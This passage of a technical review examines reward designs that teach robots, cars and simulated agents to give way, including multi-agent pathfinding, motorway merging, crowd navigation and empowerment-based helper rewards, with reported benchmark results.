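The angle also determines who gives way when two agents choose conflicting moves. The program checks the agents' moves from highest angle to lowest. It replaces a move into a wall with waiting and penalizes the agent 2 points. If two agents would collide, the program stops both from moving, and only the agent with the higher angle receives the 2-point penalty. If waiting causes a new conflict, the program checks the agents involved again.

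PRIMAL penalized every agent in a collision equally, so two agents facing each other had the same reason to yield. In SYLPH, the more altruistic agent has the stronger reason to yield. Agents exchange their angles through a communication network, so each can consider how its partner is likely to behave. With only five angles to choose from, two agents will sometimes choose the same one, and the rule as He and colleagues write it then penalizes neither.

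He et al. first tested SYLPH on two agents that had to swap ends of a narrow corridor. In 80 percent of the episodes the corridor had two recesses, and in the rest the agents could pass each other only at its ends. SYLPH got both agents to their goals, while a modernised version of PRIMAL averaged about 1.7 goals. He et al. infer that PRIMAL always got both agents to their goals when the corridor had recesses, and only one when it didn't. But that would average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 goals, so PRIMAL probably also failed in some other cases.

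The main tests used maps of 32 by 32 squares with up to 300 agents:

- **Random obstacles.** SYLPH did better than two other leading learned methods of the time, SCRIMP and DCC, and better than EECBS, a planner that guarantees paths close to the best. LaCAM, a faster planner without that guarantee, solved more of the crowded maps.
- **Rooms and doorways.** SYLPH again did better than the learned methods and EECBS, and it generally solved more maps than LaCAM.
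- **Mazes.** SYLPH beat the learned methods and was about level with EECBS.

None of the methods matched LNS2, a planner that starts with colliding paths and repairs them in groups. On a random map with 200 agents, LNS2 took 1.6 seconds on average and SYLPH took 101. LNS2 is written in a faster programming language, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### How much the partner's reward contributes

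He and colleagues added SYLPH's components to the modernised PRIMAL one at a time and trained each version with eight agents. In mazes, the results were:

| Version | Blocking per episode | Goals reached, out of 8 | Change in episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernised PRIMAL | 27.2 | 7.38 | |
| With a transformer instead of the older memory network | 14.5 | 7.56 | −16% |
| With partners, angles and communication | 1.7 | 7.84 | −43% |
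| With angle-based fines (full SYLPH) | 0.5 | 7.98 | −59% |

Blocking fell most sharply at the stage that added the social components, from 2.8 to 0.6 on random maps and from 2.1 to 0.4 on maps with rooms. But this stage added both the shared reward and the exchange of information between partners, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Replacing the memory network, a change unrelated to social preferences, had already halved blocking in mazes.

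In a second test, He et al. examined whether agents benefit from choosing a suitable angle or merely from having different ones. They gave agents random angles instead of learned ones. When the angles changed on every step, the agents learned nothing useful. When each agent kept its random angle for a whole episode, or until it changed partners, training went only slightly worse than with learned angles on random maps and maps with rooms, but clearly worse in mazes. When they tested the finished policies on 200 instances of each map type, the differences were statistically significant on every type.

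On the easier maps, much of the benefit seems to come from agents differing from one another for a while. This fits the doorway game, where breaking the tie helped far more than removing the conflict of interest. He and colleagues suggest that eight agents on an easy map don't get into enough conflicts for the choice of angle to matter.

SYLPH also kept a blocking penalty. An agent loses 1 point for each agent it blocks, and its partner's reward includes the same penalties. Unlike its predecessors, SYLPH did not copy a central planner's moves, so it is better evidence than PRIMAL that rewards can teach agents to give way. But its environment reward is not based purely on outcomes, because it still penalizes a specific act, blocking, that a program has to detect.

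### What the leading methods learn from

Most of the strongest learned methods now copy planners. Jain and colleagues built HMAGAT this way because demonstrations are easy to get from good planners and imitation had consistently beaten reinforcement learning in earlier studies. They trained it on 21,000 problems solved by LaCAM3, a recent version of LaCAM. HMAGAT outperformed MAPF-GPT, an imitation model 85 times as large that had learned from 3.75 million problems. It uses reinforcement learning only for a small extra module that adjusts how randomly the agents choose their moves.

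Jain and colleagues attribute the result to modelling groups instead of pairs. When several agents meet, the best plan for each pair may be a poor plan for the group. SYLPH has the same limitation because an agent considers only one partner's reward, even if giving way to that partner gets in the way of a third agent.

*Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) also relies on imitation. Its agents exchange four rounds of messages with their neighbours before each move. Training adjusts an agent's message if a different one would have helped a neighbour choose the expert's move. The agents learn to share useful information without being told what to send or rewarded for helping.

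Sartoretti's group has also moved back towards planners. *PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, August 2026) uses reinforcement learning, but during training the planner LaCAM3 takes over when the policy is uncertain about an agent's next move, and the policy also learns to copy LaCAM3's moves. Like SYLPH, *PRIMAL3* compares shortest paths to find conflicts, but it uses those conflicts to decide which agents exchange messages, not whose reward an agent shares.

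While the robots are moving, PRIMAL3 also relies on a rule-based method called PIBT. Agents take turns choosing a square in order of priority. If an agent chooses an occupied square, the occupant inherits its priority and tries to move out of the way. An agent's priority grows the longer it travels without reaching its goal, so no agent has to give way indefinitely. PIBT gives the agents an explicit convention for giving way, so they don't have to discover one through a reward.

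He and colleagues tested the contribution of each part in mazes with 64 agents:

| Version of PRIMAL3 | Episodes in which all agents arrived |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.5% |
| With the ordinary PIBT rule | 88.0% |
| Without LaCAM3 during training | 77.0% |
| Also without communication | 48.0% |
| Also without information about bottlenecks and dead ends | 23.5% |

The 77 percent shows that reinforcement learning can achieve a lot without demonstrations. But it relies heavily on the designer, who supplies facts about the map and decides which agents should communicate. The drop from 77 to 48 percent suggests that communication could account for much of the combined effect of SYLPH's social components.

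On larger random maps, PRIMAL3 brought all 10,000 agents to their goals in 95 percent of episodes, compared with 25 percent for HMAGAT. It also completed a single test with 100,000 agents. But search-based planners are still better in crowded mazes. With 128 agents in a maze, PRIMAL3 got all of them to their goals only about half the time.

Other researchers use learning to improve a planner instead of replacing it. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, including systems that learn which part of a plan to repair. It presents social preferences such as SYLPH's as one approach among many.

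### One-way traffic from a team reward

The best evidence against the claim that rewards can't teach conventions comes from Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*. The only task reward is the number of goals that all the agents together reach on each step. There are no demonstrations, blocking penalties or social preferences. Choe trained the policies on small maps with at most 140 agents and then tested them with 10,000:

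| Map | Goals per step, Choe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42.3 | 42.8 |
| Sorting centre | 44.2 | 44.3 |
| Berlin streets | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| Paris streets | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| Random, 20% obstacles | 47.5 | 45.9 |

Each step took less than 10 milliseconds to compute. The planner with the highest warehouse score took 1.8 seconds.

A single neural network takes the whole map and the current traffic as input and gives each square a score for waiting and for moving in each direction. Every agent combines these scores with the way to its own goal. It considers routes up to four steps long, so training can adjust the scores of squares the agent has not reached yet. Another calculation makes a move less likely when several agents would move into the same square or when the agent ahead is about to come the other way.

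Choe tested the effect of looking ahead by comparing this policy with one that considers only the next step. In a warehouse with 400 agents, looking ahead reduced the share of agents that left a narrow passage by the end they had entered from 12.3 to 7.1 percent. Neighbouring agents less often tried to move towards each other, and throughput rose from 8.4 to 9.2. In one passage that Choe examined closely, traffic ran almost entirely in one direction. This is very close to the convention that Damani and colleagues taught with labels, but here nobody wrote the rule, and the preferred direction can change with the traffic.

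The comparison with PRIMAL2 isn't entirely fair, because Choe's policy is centralised. PRIMAL2's agents each see 11 by 11 squares and decide separately. Choe's network receives information about the whole map, and the calculation that adjusts competing moves covers all the agents together. When Choe removed this calculation and retrained the policy, throughput with 12,000 agents on the map with 20 percent obstacles nearly halved, from 54.5 to 27.9. With 10 percent obstacles, it fell by only 2.4 percent. A team reward can therefore produce a convention for giving way, but on crowded maps it seems to need a policy that can coordinate the agents' moves, so the reward may not be enough for robots that have to decide on their own.

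A reward for the total number of goals also doesn't protect individual robots. If one robot in 10,000 waits forever at a junction while the others pass, the team loses at most about a ten-thousandth of its throughput, and may even gain if that robot would have held up traffic. Choe leaves fairness between agents to future work.

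## Merging traffic and crowded walkways

A warehouse planner has every robot's destination, but people on a road or pavement have their own aims and don't announce them. A program that rewards considerate behaviour there has less information to use.

Suppose a car is about to join a motorway from a ramp, and car A is level with it in the nearest lane. If the road ahead of A is clear, A can help by speeding up so that the other car can slip in behind. If a lorry is just ahead and nobody is behind, A can help by slowing down. If there are cars close in front and close behind but the next lane is empty, A can help by changing lanes. Each of these moves would be useless or dangerous in one of the other situations. The right move also depends on what the joining driver does. If that driver has already braked to drop in behind A, A would close the gap by braking too.

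### Paying cars to let an ambulance through

One way to avoid rewarding a particular move is to let road users transfer reward to one another. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent can propose a contract before the game starts. A contract is a rule for transferring reward between agents, depending on what happens. If any agent refuses, the game goes ahead without the contract. If all accept, the transfers apply, but the agents can still choose any action.

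In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a contract makes a defector pay the other player more than 2. This works like the designer's bonus for cooperating, except that the money comes from the defector instead of the designer. Two selfish players would sign, since each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

In the driving experiment, Emergency Merge, one or more cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 points for every step it is on the road, and a car loses 1. Cars can drive at most a quarter as fast as the ambulance, so selfish cars that hurry to the merge delay the ambulance. If a car delays itself by 10 steps and saves the ambulance 10, the car loses 10 points and the ambulance gains 1,000. Both are better off if the ambulance gives the car more than 10 but fewer than 1,000 points in return.

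The payment depends on distance. When the ambulance crosses the merge, it pays each car behind it a fixed rate per unit of distance, and each car ahead pays the ambulance at the same rate. The ambulance proposes the rate, but Christoffersen and colleagues chose the feature by hand, as they did in the river and apple games:

| Game | What triggers a payment | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Merge | Distance behind or ahead of the ambulance | 0 to 100 per unit |
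| Cleanup | A piece of waste removed | 0 to 0.2 |
| Harvest | Eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |

The experiments compared contracts with a central controller that chose every agent's moves to maximise the total reward. In Emergency Merge, contracts did about as well as the controller and much better than selfish training, even with a standard learning algorithm. The standard algorithm did poorly in Harvest and in Cleanup with four or eight agents, so the agents there needed a two-stage method. They first learned to play under randomly drawn contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, contracts matched or beat the controller, except in Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly faced a dilemma.

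The merge was the easiest of the three. The cars controlled only their forward acceleration, while built-in controllers handled the merging and prevented collisions. No car could change lanes or outrun the ambulance, and it was clear in advance who should go first. Giving way was therefore close to a single recognisable act, falling behind the ambulance. Between two ordinary cars, a bonus for being behind would reward both for hanging back.

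### What a contract has to contain

Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that contracts can, in principle, resolve any social dilemma in which all agents see the full state of the game. The theorem assumes that only one agent makes proposals and that a contract may set a different payment for every combination of state and actions. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents then earn the highest possible total. (Such an equilibrium has to hold from every state onwards, which rules out empty threats.) The argument runs as follows:

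1. The proposer finds the joint policy with the highest total reward.
2. It writes a contract that heavily fines any agent for departing from this policy, so nobody gains by departing.
3. The others accept as long as they do no worse than without a contract.
4. The proposer charges them a signing fee that takes everything above that level. Its own share is therefore largest when the total is largest.

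The result is efficient but can be very unfair, because the proposer keeps the entire gain. The theorem can also fail if several agents can make proposals.

A more serious problem for the designer is that the contract in the proof already contains the best joint policy. At the motorway merge, it would have to specify whether A should speed up, slow down or change lanes in every arrangement of traffic. If every departure from the policy can be detected from the next state, the contract needs only a payment for each pair of successive states. But with five cars and 100 possible positions for each, there are 10 billion states and 10²⁰ pairs. The experiments replaced this table with one rate and one feature. The theorem shows that suitable incentives exist, but someone still has to supply the feature, and Christoffersen and colleagues leave learning it to future work.

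### Estimating a driver's social value orientation

An outcome-based reward doesn't need such a feature, but a car needs estimates of what other drivers value and how much weight they give to one another. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimate both from recorded traffic. They first learn a reward function from how people drive. They then compute the path a driver would take at each possible angle of social value orientation, assuming that all drivers respond as well as they can to one another. The angle whose path best matches the driver's real movements becomes the estimate, and the car uses it to predict what the driver will do next.

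They tested the predictions on 92 motorway merges. The table gives the squared error in predicted positions, relative to the simplest model:

| How the model treats drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| They see each other as obstacles that stay in lane | 1.00 |
| They respond to each other selfishly | 0.95 |
| Each has one fixed angle during the merge | 0.82 |
| Each has an angle that the model keeps re-estimating | 0.75 |

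The 25 percent reduction that Schwarting and colleagues emphasise is relative to the first row. Relative to selfish drivers who respond to each other, the reduction is about 20 percent, which is still substantial.

The estimated angle changes too quickly to be a stable personality trait. In one merge, both drivers looked selfish after two seconds. After five seconds, the main-lane driver dropped back and looked prosocial, then closed the gap once the other car was in and looked selfish again. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than those already on the motorway, but this could reflect their situation as much as their character, because their lane is about to end.

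In a merge that *SocialTraj* (2025) analyses, the estimated angle for a yielding driver rose to about 135° and later fell to about 22°. At 135°, the formula gives the driver's own reward a weight of −0.7, which would mean the driver was trying to reduce their own reward. More likely, the driver briefly made room and the model could not represent this any better.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) argues that the angle is hard to measure partly because the formula separates a driver's own reward from the other driver's, even though avoiding a collision benefits both. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody, including themselves. It also points out that drivers can't see where others want to go, so they can consider other people's safety and comfort but not their goals.

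### Training cars to make room

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, use social value orientation to train cars instead of to predict drivers. Each autonomous car learns from

$$R = r\cos\phi + (R_{\text{AV}}\sin\theta + R_{\text{HV}}\cos\theta)\sin\phi$$

where *r* is the reward for its own driving, $R_{\text{AV}}$ is the reward of other autonomous cars, and $R_{\text{HV}}$ is that of human drivers. The angle φ sets how much others matter, and θ divides this concern between the two groups. The car doesn't need to know a human driver's goals because it uses visible quantities such as speed, and nearby drivers count for more. Both social terms also include a reward for a successful merge.

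In the simulation, a human-driven car has to join a motorway with four autonomous cars on it. The most important autonomous car learned to slow down, move to the left lane to open a gap, and later move back to get around a slower car. The other autonomous cars helped by accelerating. A single reward produced all three considerate moves from the motorway example without anyone specifying when to use each one.

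When all four cars were altruistic, 12 percent of merges failed, compared with 74 percent when only one was. Cars also travelled farther on average, 334 metres versus 269, even though some had to slow down. Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no car could make room alone, which partly explains the poor result for a single altruist. The human drivers were also simulated, with a rather conservative model.

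The reward is less general than the formula suggests. By the paper's own account, the bonus for a successful merge dominates training, with roughly ten times the influence of anything else. The cars are therefore rewarded mainly for one named event, however they bring it about. A designer who wanted them to help somebody reach an exit would have to name that event too.

Toghi and colleagues also trained cars with many different values of φ. Crashes and failed merges were least common at an intermediate angle, not at complete altruism. A completely altruistic car gets no reward for its own driving, but a successful merge also depends on that driving.

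### When to ask a crowd to move

Pedestrians can move aside more easily than cars, so a robot in a crowd can go around them or ask them to make way. *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) gives a simulated robot a beeper and analyses its use with the four payoffs of a sequential social dilemma. If the robot and the crowd both give way, everyone gets through. A robot that always gives way gets the sucker's payoff, which is slow progress. Beeping is the temptation, but if the robot does it too often, the crowd jams and both sides lose.

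The robot gets close to 1 point for reaching its goal, slightly less if it is late, and loses 0.25 for a collision. The social part of the reward consists of two penalties that depend on the distance *d* to the nearest person, in metres:

- Beeping at somebody less than 1 metre away costs 0.2 × (1 − *d*).
- Coming within 0.2 metres of somebody without beeping costs 0.5 × (0.2 − *d*).

These are penalties for two specific acts, so the reward doesn't measure how well the crowd is doing. Nishimura and Yonetani chose the larger factor for crowding so that its penalty would be larger than the one for beeping. With these distances, however, beeping has the larger penalty. Crowding loses at most 0.1 points, and a beep at somebody half a metre away already loses that much.

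They compared the robot with SARL, an earlier method without a beeper, in 500 tests for each crowd size. Each cell gives the percentage for the beeping robot first, then for SARL:

| Pedestrians | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.8 / 96.6 | 2.0 / 3.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| 10 | 90.4 / 92.2 | 8.6 / 4.6 | 0.4 / 3.2 |
| 15 | 88.0 / 77.8 | 11.8 / 6.4 | 0.2 / 15.8 |
| 20 | 90.6 / 70.0 | 9.4 / 18.4 | 0.0 / 11.6 |

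The clearest gain is in efficiency, because the beeping robot almost never got stuck. Safety results were mixed. Collisions nearly doubled in crowds of 10 and 15 but halved in crowds of 20, where SARL had been hard to train. Successful trips took about 12 seconds with either method.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the reward, since SARL lacked both the beeper and the penalties. When Nishimura and Yonetani varied the beeping penalty between half and twice its usual size, success changed by at most five percentage points, with no steady trend. Having the beeper may therefore matter more than the exact size of the penalty. Real people might also learn to ignore the beeps, while the simulated pedestrians follow a fixed rule and move away from every one.

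### A penalty for passing on the wrong side

A robot can often get past people without a beeper if everyone knows which side to take. Unlike two agents at a doorway, two agents on a wide walkway can pass each other by doing the same thing, such as each moving to their own right.

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) built such a rule into the reward in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it is hard to describe exactly how people move around each other but easy to say what they shouldn't do. For passing on the right, the robot loses reward whenever somebody is coming towards it between 1 and 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. Similar zones cover crossing and overtaking. The zones don't have to be precise, because a small bias is enough to break the tie. Training still worked with zones 30 percent smaller, though it took 1,250 episodes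 instead of 700. Larger zones could make training unstable.

The table shows how often pairs of simulated agents followed the right-hand rule, which means passing on the right and overtaking on the left. Extra time is the delay compared with going straight to the goal at the preferred speed.

| Training | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
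| Right-hand penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |
| Left-hand penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |

Even without a penalty, the agents developed a convention, but it mixed the two human ones by favouring the right for both passing and overtaking. The penalty made their behaviour match a human custom and slowed them by a few hundredths of a second. Groups of four agents followed the right-hand rule less reliably, in 70 to 88 percent of cases. Chen and colleagues also tested the right-hand version on a real robot in a busy university building. It made ten trips at walking speed, with about ten people a minute coming within 2 metres, and the safety driver never had to intervene.

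The rule works only where people share it, and the preferred side differs between countries. If a robot moves to its right and a pedestrian moves to their left, both end up on the same side of the walkway and face each other again. Chen and colleagues could train a left-hand version by mirroring the zones, so moving the robot to another country is manageable. An airport is harder, because the robot may meet people with both customs within a minute. A rule about which side to pass on also doesn't settle who goes first where there is room for only one. The corridor conventions taught to warehouse robots were meant to settle that.

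### How researchers now measure consideration

Many recent rewards for merging are still sums of terms that designers weight by hand. *CARGO* (2026) combines terms for collisions, speed, the gap to the car in front and late merging. Only cars on the ramp are penalized for merging late, but the autonomous cars share a team reward, so those on the main road also have an incentive to let ramp cars in. *Z-Merge* (2025) adds penalties for queues, for getting stuck at the end of the ramp and for unnecessary lane changes. If a lane change that benefits only somebody else counts as unnecessary, the last penalty would discourage a considerate move.

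Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, measure consideration by how far drivers depart from what they would otherwise have done to keep everyone safe. They reject weighted rewards partly because other drivers' objectives are unknown and may mix many concerns. Leaving out some smaller terms, their model chooses the two drivers' controls $u_1$ and $u_2$ to minimise

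$$\gamma_1\|u_1 - u_1^{\text{des}}\|^2 + \gamma_2\|u_2 - u_2^{\text{des}}\|^2$$

while avoiding a collision. Here $u^{\text{des}}$ is what a driver would have done alone, and a smaller γ means that the driver takes more responsibility. Suppose one car has to brake and the other accelerate by a combined 4 m/s². If their γ values are 1 and 3, the first car contributes 3 and the second 1. The model learns these values from recorded traffic, and it can treat braking and accelerating alike. But it has to assume what each driver wanted to do, for example to keep a constant speed, and it misses courtesies that have nothing to do with safety.

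Another approach, used in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), adds an intrinsic reward based on the extra travel time that a car's choice of route causes others. This helped the cars reach the best overall traffic pattern sooner. Calculating the reward requires simulating what would have happened otherwise, much like the blocking test for warehouse robots. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026), training 414 autonomous cars on a model of Ingolstadt's roads takes about 4.1 million such simulations. Giving the reward only to the most influential cars reduced this number and, in two tests, kept about 68 and 82 percent of the benefit to human drivers. Cars trained with this reward may have slower journeys than selfish cars would.

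*VehicleArena* (2026) applies a similar comparison to AI models that drive a simulated car. It compares delays, collisions and missed arrivals among surrounding vehicles with those in the same traffic under a standard simulator's control. Among seven models, GPT-5.6-Sol imposed the largest overall burden. On basic tasks, this was mainly because it drove slowly and often didn't finish, so cautious driving can still burden others. Qwen3.8-27B imposed the smallest burden on basic tasks but the largest on tasks with several agents, which suggests that a single score for consideration could be misleading.

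For robots among pedestrians, researchers increasingly use human judgement as the standard. *E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model on examples and preferences, then scores it on whether it picks the right action and how closely its text matches human annotations. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025) uses similarity of meaning as the reward. This avoids having to define consideration, but similarity is a risky measure of movement, since "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" differ by only one word. Several actions may also be equally acceptable in the same scene, so the *MAction-SocialNav* (2025) dataset allows more than one correct answer. A robot that slows down doesn't have to count as wrong just because an annotator would have stepped aside.

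## Opening a door for someone: rewards for influence and for others' options

A person can hold a door open for a stranger without knowing where the stranger is going. Several researchers have built rewards on this idea. An agent's reward depends on what other agents are able to do next, or on how much it changes what they do. The designer doesn't specify which actions are helpful, and in the simplest versions the agent never sees anyone else's reward.

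### Counting the places another agent can reach

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) train a helper with no task of its own to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible. They measure choice in three ways.

Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after *n* steps. Suppose the leader stands on square 2 in a row of seven squares, with a door on square 4, and can move one square or stay put on each step. In three steps it can reach squares 1 to 3 if the door is shut, and squares 1 to 5 if it is open. A helper who opens the door raises the count from 3 to 5. But if the helper looks only one step ahead, the count is 3 either way, so opening the door seems useless.

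Entropic choice replaces the count with the entropy of the leader's future state, a measure of how hard that state is to predict:

$$EC = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log p(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the leader will be in state *s* after *n* steps. Five equally likely squares give an entropy of 2.3 bits, and three give 1.6. A square that the leader reaches once in a thousand attempts adds a full point to discrete choice but hardly anything to entropic choice. The calculation takes the helper's actions as given, since otherwise the helper could raise the entropy by moving at random.

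Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next move. It takes much less computation, but it measures something different. A leader with a clear path to its goal scores low because its next move is obvious, while one undecided between two apples scores higher.

Franzmeyer and colleagues justify these measures with the theoretical result that, for most reward functions, optimal policies tend to keep their options open. More options should therefore help most leaders, though not every leader in every situation.

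### Doors, apples and a game of tag

The first tests took place on a small grid. In one layout, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open, but the apple was at the end of a dead-end passage that the helper could block. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps and gave the helper a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7.

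With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper opened the door and stayed out of the passage. With a short horizon and the lower discount factor, it left the door shut. The worst result came with a short horizon and the higher discount factor, when the helper stood in the entrance to the passage and the leader could never reach its apple.

A dead end offers few moves, so a helper that looks only a few steps ahead is rewarded for keeping the leader out of it. A horizon of twelve steps covers this whole grid, which gives the leader about as many options inside the passage as outside, and blocking the passage can only remove some. Looking far enough ahead to cover a warehouse map would take a great deal of computation, so the problem could easily return there. An earlier method called Assistance via Empowerment, which needs access to a simulator, was even more sensitive to the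 horizon. Of the horizons from 1 to 12, only a horizon of 2 led the helper to both open the door and leave the passage free.

The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a well-trained partner, the leader had 55 percent of the maximum possible choice and 94 percent of the normalised reward. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19 and 4 percent. A helper that learned only from the leader's choice became about as useful as one that learned from the leader's reward.

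In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three chasers. The leader's choice, a measure of the options open to it, was 57 percent of the maximum when it did well and 27 percent when it did badly. Helpers trained on the leader's choice protected it better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty for being caught arrives rarely, while choice changes on every step.

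The idea also worked in a task without movement. A helper handed out three types of resource to two consumers with different preferences. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34 percent of the time when the helper acted at random, and 7 to 8 percent of the time when it maximised their choice. A helper that knew their preferences did no better, at 8 percent.

These are good results, but the foraging and tag helpers had more information than the method is supposed to need. Franzmeyer and colleagues computed immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, rather than estimating it from the leader's behaviour, to keep estimation errors from affecting the results. The leader's policy had been trained on its reward, so the helper may have received some information about the leader's goals. Both games also suit the measure, because a leader with few options in them is usually in trouble.

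### More options in a corridor

In the seven-square corridor from the doorway example, agent A stands on square 3 and agent B on square 5. There is an open room at each end and a bay beside square 2. The table counts the squares B can reach in three steps if A stays in the position shown:

| A's position | Squares B can reach |
|---|---|
| Square 4, right behind B | 4 |
| Square 3 | 5 |
| Square 2 | 6 |
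| In the bay | 7 |

If B wants to go west, this order is right, and A should back into the bay. If both agents want to go east, A should follow B, but following lowers the count from 5 to 4, while backing into the bay raises it to 7 by opening squares B doesn't need. The reward is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on B's goal. If B were also rewarded for A's options, both agents would have a reason to retreat, much as with a bonus for waiting.

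Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose counting goals instead of states. Their measure of a person's power is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $V_g$ is the probability that the person could achieve goal *g*. They set ζ above 1 to favour reliable options. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can certainly achieve give 1 bit of power, while four goals with a 50 percent chance each give 0 bits.

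Suppose the only goals that count are being in the west room and being in the east room. B has 0 bits when A is in the way, because it can reach only the east room, and 1 bit when A is in the bay, because it can reach both. A no longer gains anything by shuffling from square 3 to square 2, but it still earns the full bit for clearing the way west when B is going east.

Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to guess people's actual goals, because such guesses are uncertain and the goals may change. Avoiding these guesses is reasonable for a robot whose only job is to help, but in a corridor it makes the robot stand aside more often than necessary. Their robot gets no task reward, and neither does the one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which takes the same approach. An agent that also has somewhere to go would need a weight to balance other people's options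 against its own progress.

van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did combine the two. Their robot heads for its own goal and also gets an intrinsic reward for people's empowerment, which measures how much control a person's actions give them over what happens next. They report that people's travel times fell while the robot still moved efficiently.

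### Helping one person by blocking another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant recent test. Two simulated people, a user and a bystander, walk to separate goals on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. An assistant can move boxes out of the way and is rewarded for the user's empowerment over the next three steps, but not for the bystander's.

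Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each type of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random. The last column is for an assistant that infers the user's goal and helps with that instead:

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Rewarded for inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
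| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Rewarding options instead of the inferred goal made a clear difference only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on one goal treats the bystander as noise and freezes it. The empowerment calculation already assumes a bystander that moves at random, so the assistant gains less by freezing it.

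Some of the harm closely resembled the obstruction in robot pathfinding. In one layout, an assistant rewarded for empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Weighting the two people's empowerment equally was also an arbitrary choice, and with more bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

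### Rewarding influence

An agent can also earn an intrinsic reward for changing what others do, which differs from a reward for giving them options. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, an altruistic agent maximises another agent's empowerment rather than its own power over that agent.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare what another agent does with what it would have done if the first agent had acted differently. Agent *k*'s influence reward is

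$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s)\,\big]$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent *j*'s actions after the action agent *k* actually took. The second averages these probabilities over all the actions agent *k* could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. $D_{KL}$ measures how different the two distributions are, and it is zero if they are the same.

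At a doorway, suppose B can see what A does. If A waits, B goes through 90 percent of the time, and if A goes, B goes only 10 percent of the time. Using natural logarithms, A's influence reward is:

| A's usual behaviour | Reward for waiting | Reward for going | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits half the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Waits 90% of the time | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.15 |

An agent that waits half the time gets the same reward for going first as for letting B through. An agent that nearly always waits gets almost no reward for waiting, because B already expects it, and a large reward for suddenly going first. On average, it earns less than the agent that waits half the time, because the formula, like the niceness network in Coins, measures departures from habit.

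### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions with groups of five. In the basic version, only some agents earn the influence reward, and the program reads the other agents' policies to compute it. In the communication version, agents also send each other symbols and earn the reward for the influence of their messages. In the last version, each agent trains a network to predict the others' actions and uses it to estimate its own influence. The groups' total rewards were:

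| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No intrinsic reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier result) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat agents without an intrinsic reward, and none required agents to see each other's rewards. But the version that did best in Cleanup did worst of the three in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. An idle agent makes it easier for the others to harvest sustainably, so those runs would have had misleadingly high totals.

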